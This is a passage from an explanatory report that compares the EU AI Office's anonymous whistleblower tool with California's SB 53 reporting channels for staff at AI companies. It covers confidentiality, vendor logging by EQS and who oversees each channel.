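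According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a person can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and then use a secure inbox to follow her report's progress and answer questions without giving her name. As with California's monthly updates, the inbox makes her pseudonymous. The AI Office also promises a "high standard of confidentiality" and has written procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

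| | California's internal process | The AI Office's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Covered employees of a large frontier developer | People professionally connected to an AI provider |
| Who receives reports | The company, including its officers and directors | Three AI Office staff |
| When the reporter hears back | Every month | Receipt within 7 working days, feedback within 3 months or exceptionally 6 |
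| Protection against retaliation | Under SB 53 | Under the Whistleblower Directive, since 2 August 2026 |

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) gives the figure of three staff and reports that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. When the channel opened, EU law didn't yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* pointed out that, until it did, whistleblowers had to rely on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality.

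People outside Europe can use the channel too. A Californian would gain the AI Office's expertise but no European protection from retaliation. The section of SB 53 on covered employees protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list European regulators. AIWI suggests that some American reporters may qualify for protection through the SEC, and urges them to see a lawyer first.

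#### What the tool records

The Commission's public page for the tool doesn't describe what the system records about a visitor. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's launch statement, which promises "the highest level" of confidentiality and data protection, and describes the tool's encryption as certified. Neither statement shows whether the server keeps a visitor's IP address.

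The Commission has been more specific about an older channel, its anonymous tool for reporting cartels. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in WiredGov's *Antitrust*, an outside company would pass on the content of messages without any metadata that could identify the sender. This claim is useful because it distinguishes what the Commission receives from what the vendor receives, but it doesn't specify what the vendor keeps. For the channel on large online platforms, the European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* mentions encryption and refers readers to a privacy policy for details on anonymity.

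The AI Office also appears to use a vendor for its reporting tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives a web address for the tool that is on the domain of Integrity Line, the EQS system behind OpenAI's hotline. An OpenAI employee who distrusts that hotline and reports to the AI Office instead would still be trusting EQS's servers.

The AI Office and OpenAI would be separate EQS customers, and nothing suggests that EQS compares their reports. The people reading her report would work for a regulator, not her employer, which is probably the most important difference between the two channels. But a mistake or a secret court order at EQS could affect both, so they aren't fully independent. If EQS's marketing is the best available account of what the tool logs, the regulator's channel is no easier to verify than OpenAI's.

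The reporter also has to choose the right form, because the European Commission's separate tool for complaints about AI systems, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires people to identify themselves.

### Who checks the regulator

A regulator's procedures are as hard to see from outside as a company's. AIWI, which had advised the AI Office while it was drafting the policies, thought the Office's framework looked promising but added, "We cannot verify these protections in practice".

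The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, could inspect the AI Office's tool as the Garante inspected the hospital's. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules. The EDPS's *Guidelines on processing* already require institutions to protect whistleblowers' personal information, but they concern reports by the institutions' own staff. An engineer at an AI company is in a different position, because she may be accusing a company whose lawyers will ask to see the Commission's file.

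Before California passed SB 53, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argued that the state's proper handling of reports it received was perhaps even more important than protecting people from retaliation. LawAI suggested a dedicated government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. SB 53 instead lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The Labor Code requires the state to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review of the call.

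A caller can decline to give her name, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests that official programmes work better when they allow this. But the phone line can still show her number. If the state wanted AI company staff to rely on its hotline, it could publish what the phone system and web form record, and let a body outside the Attorney General's office inspect both systems.
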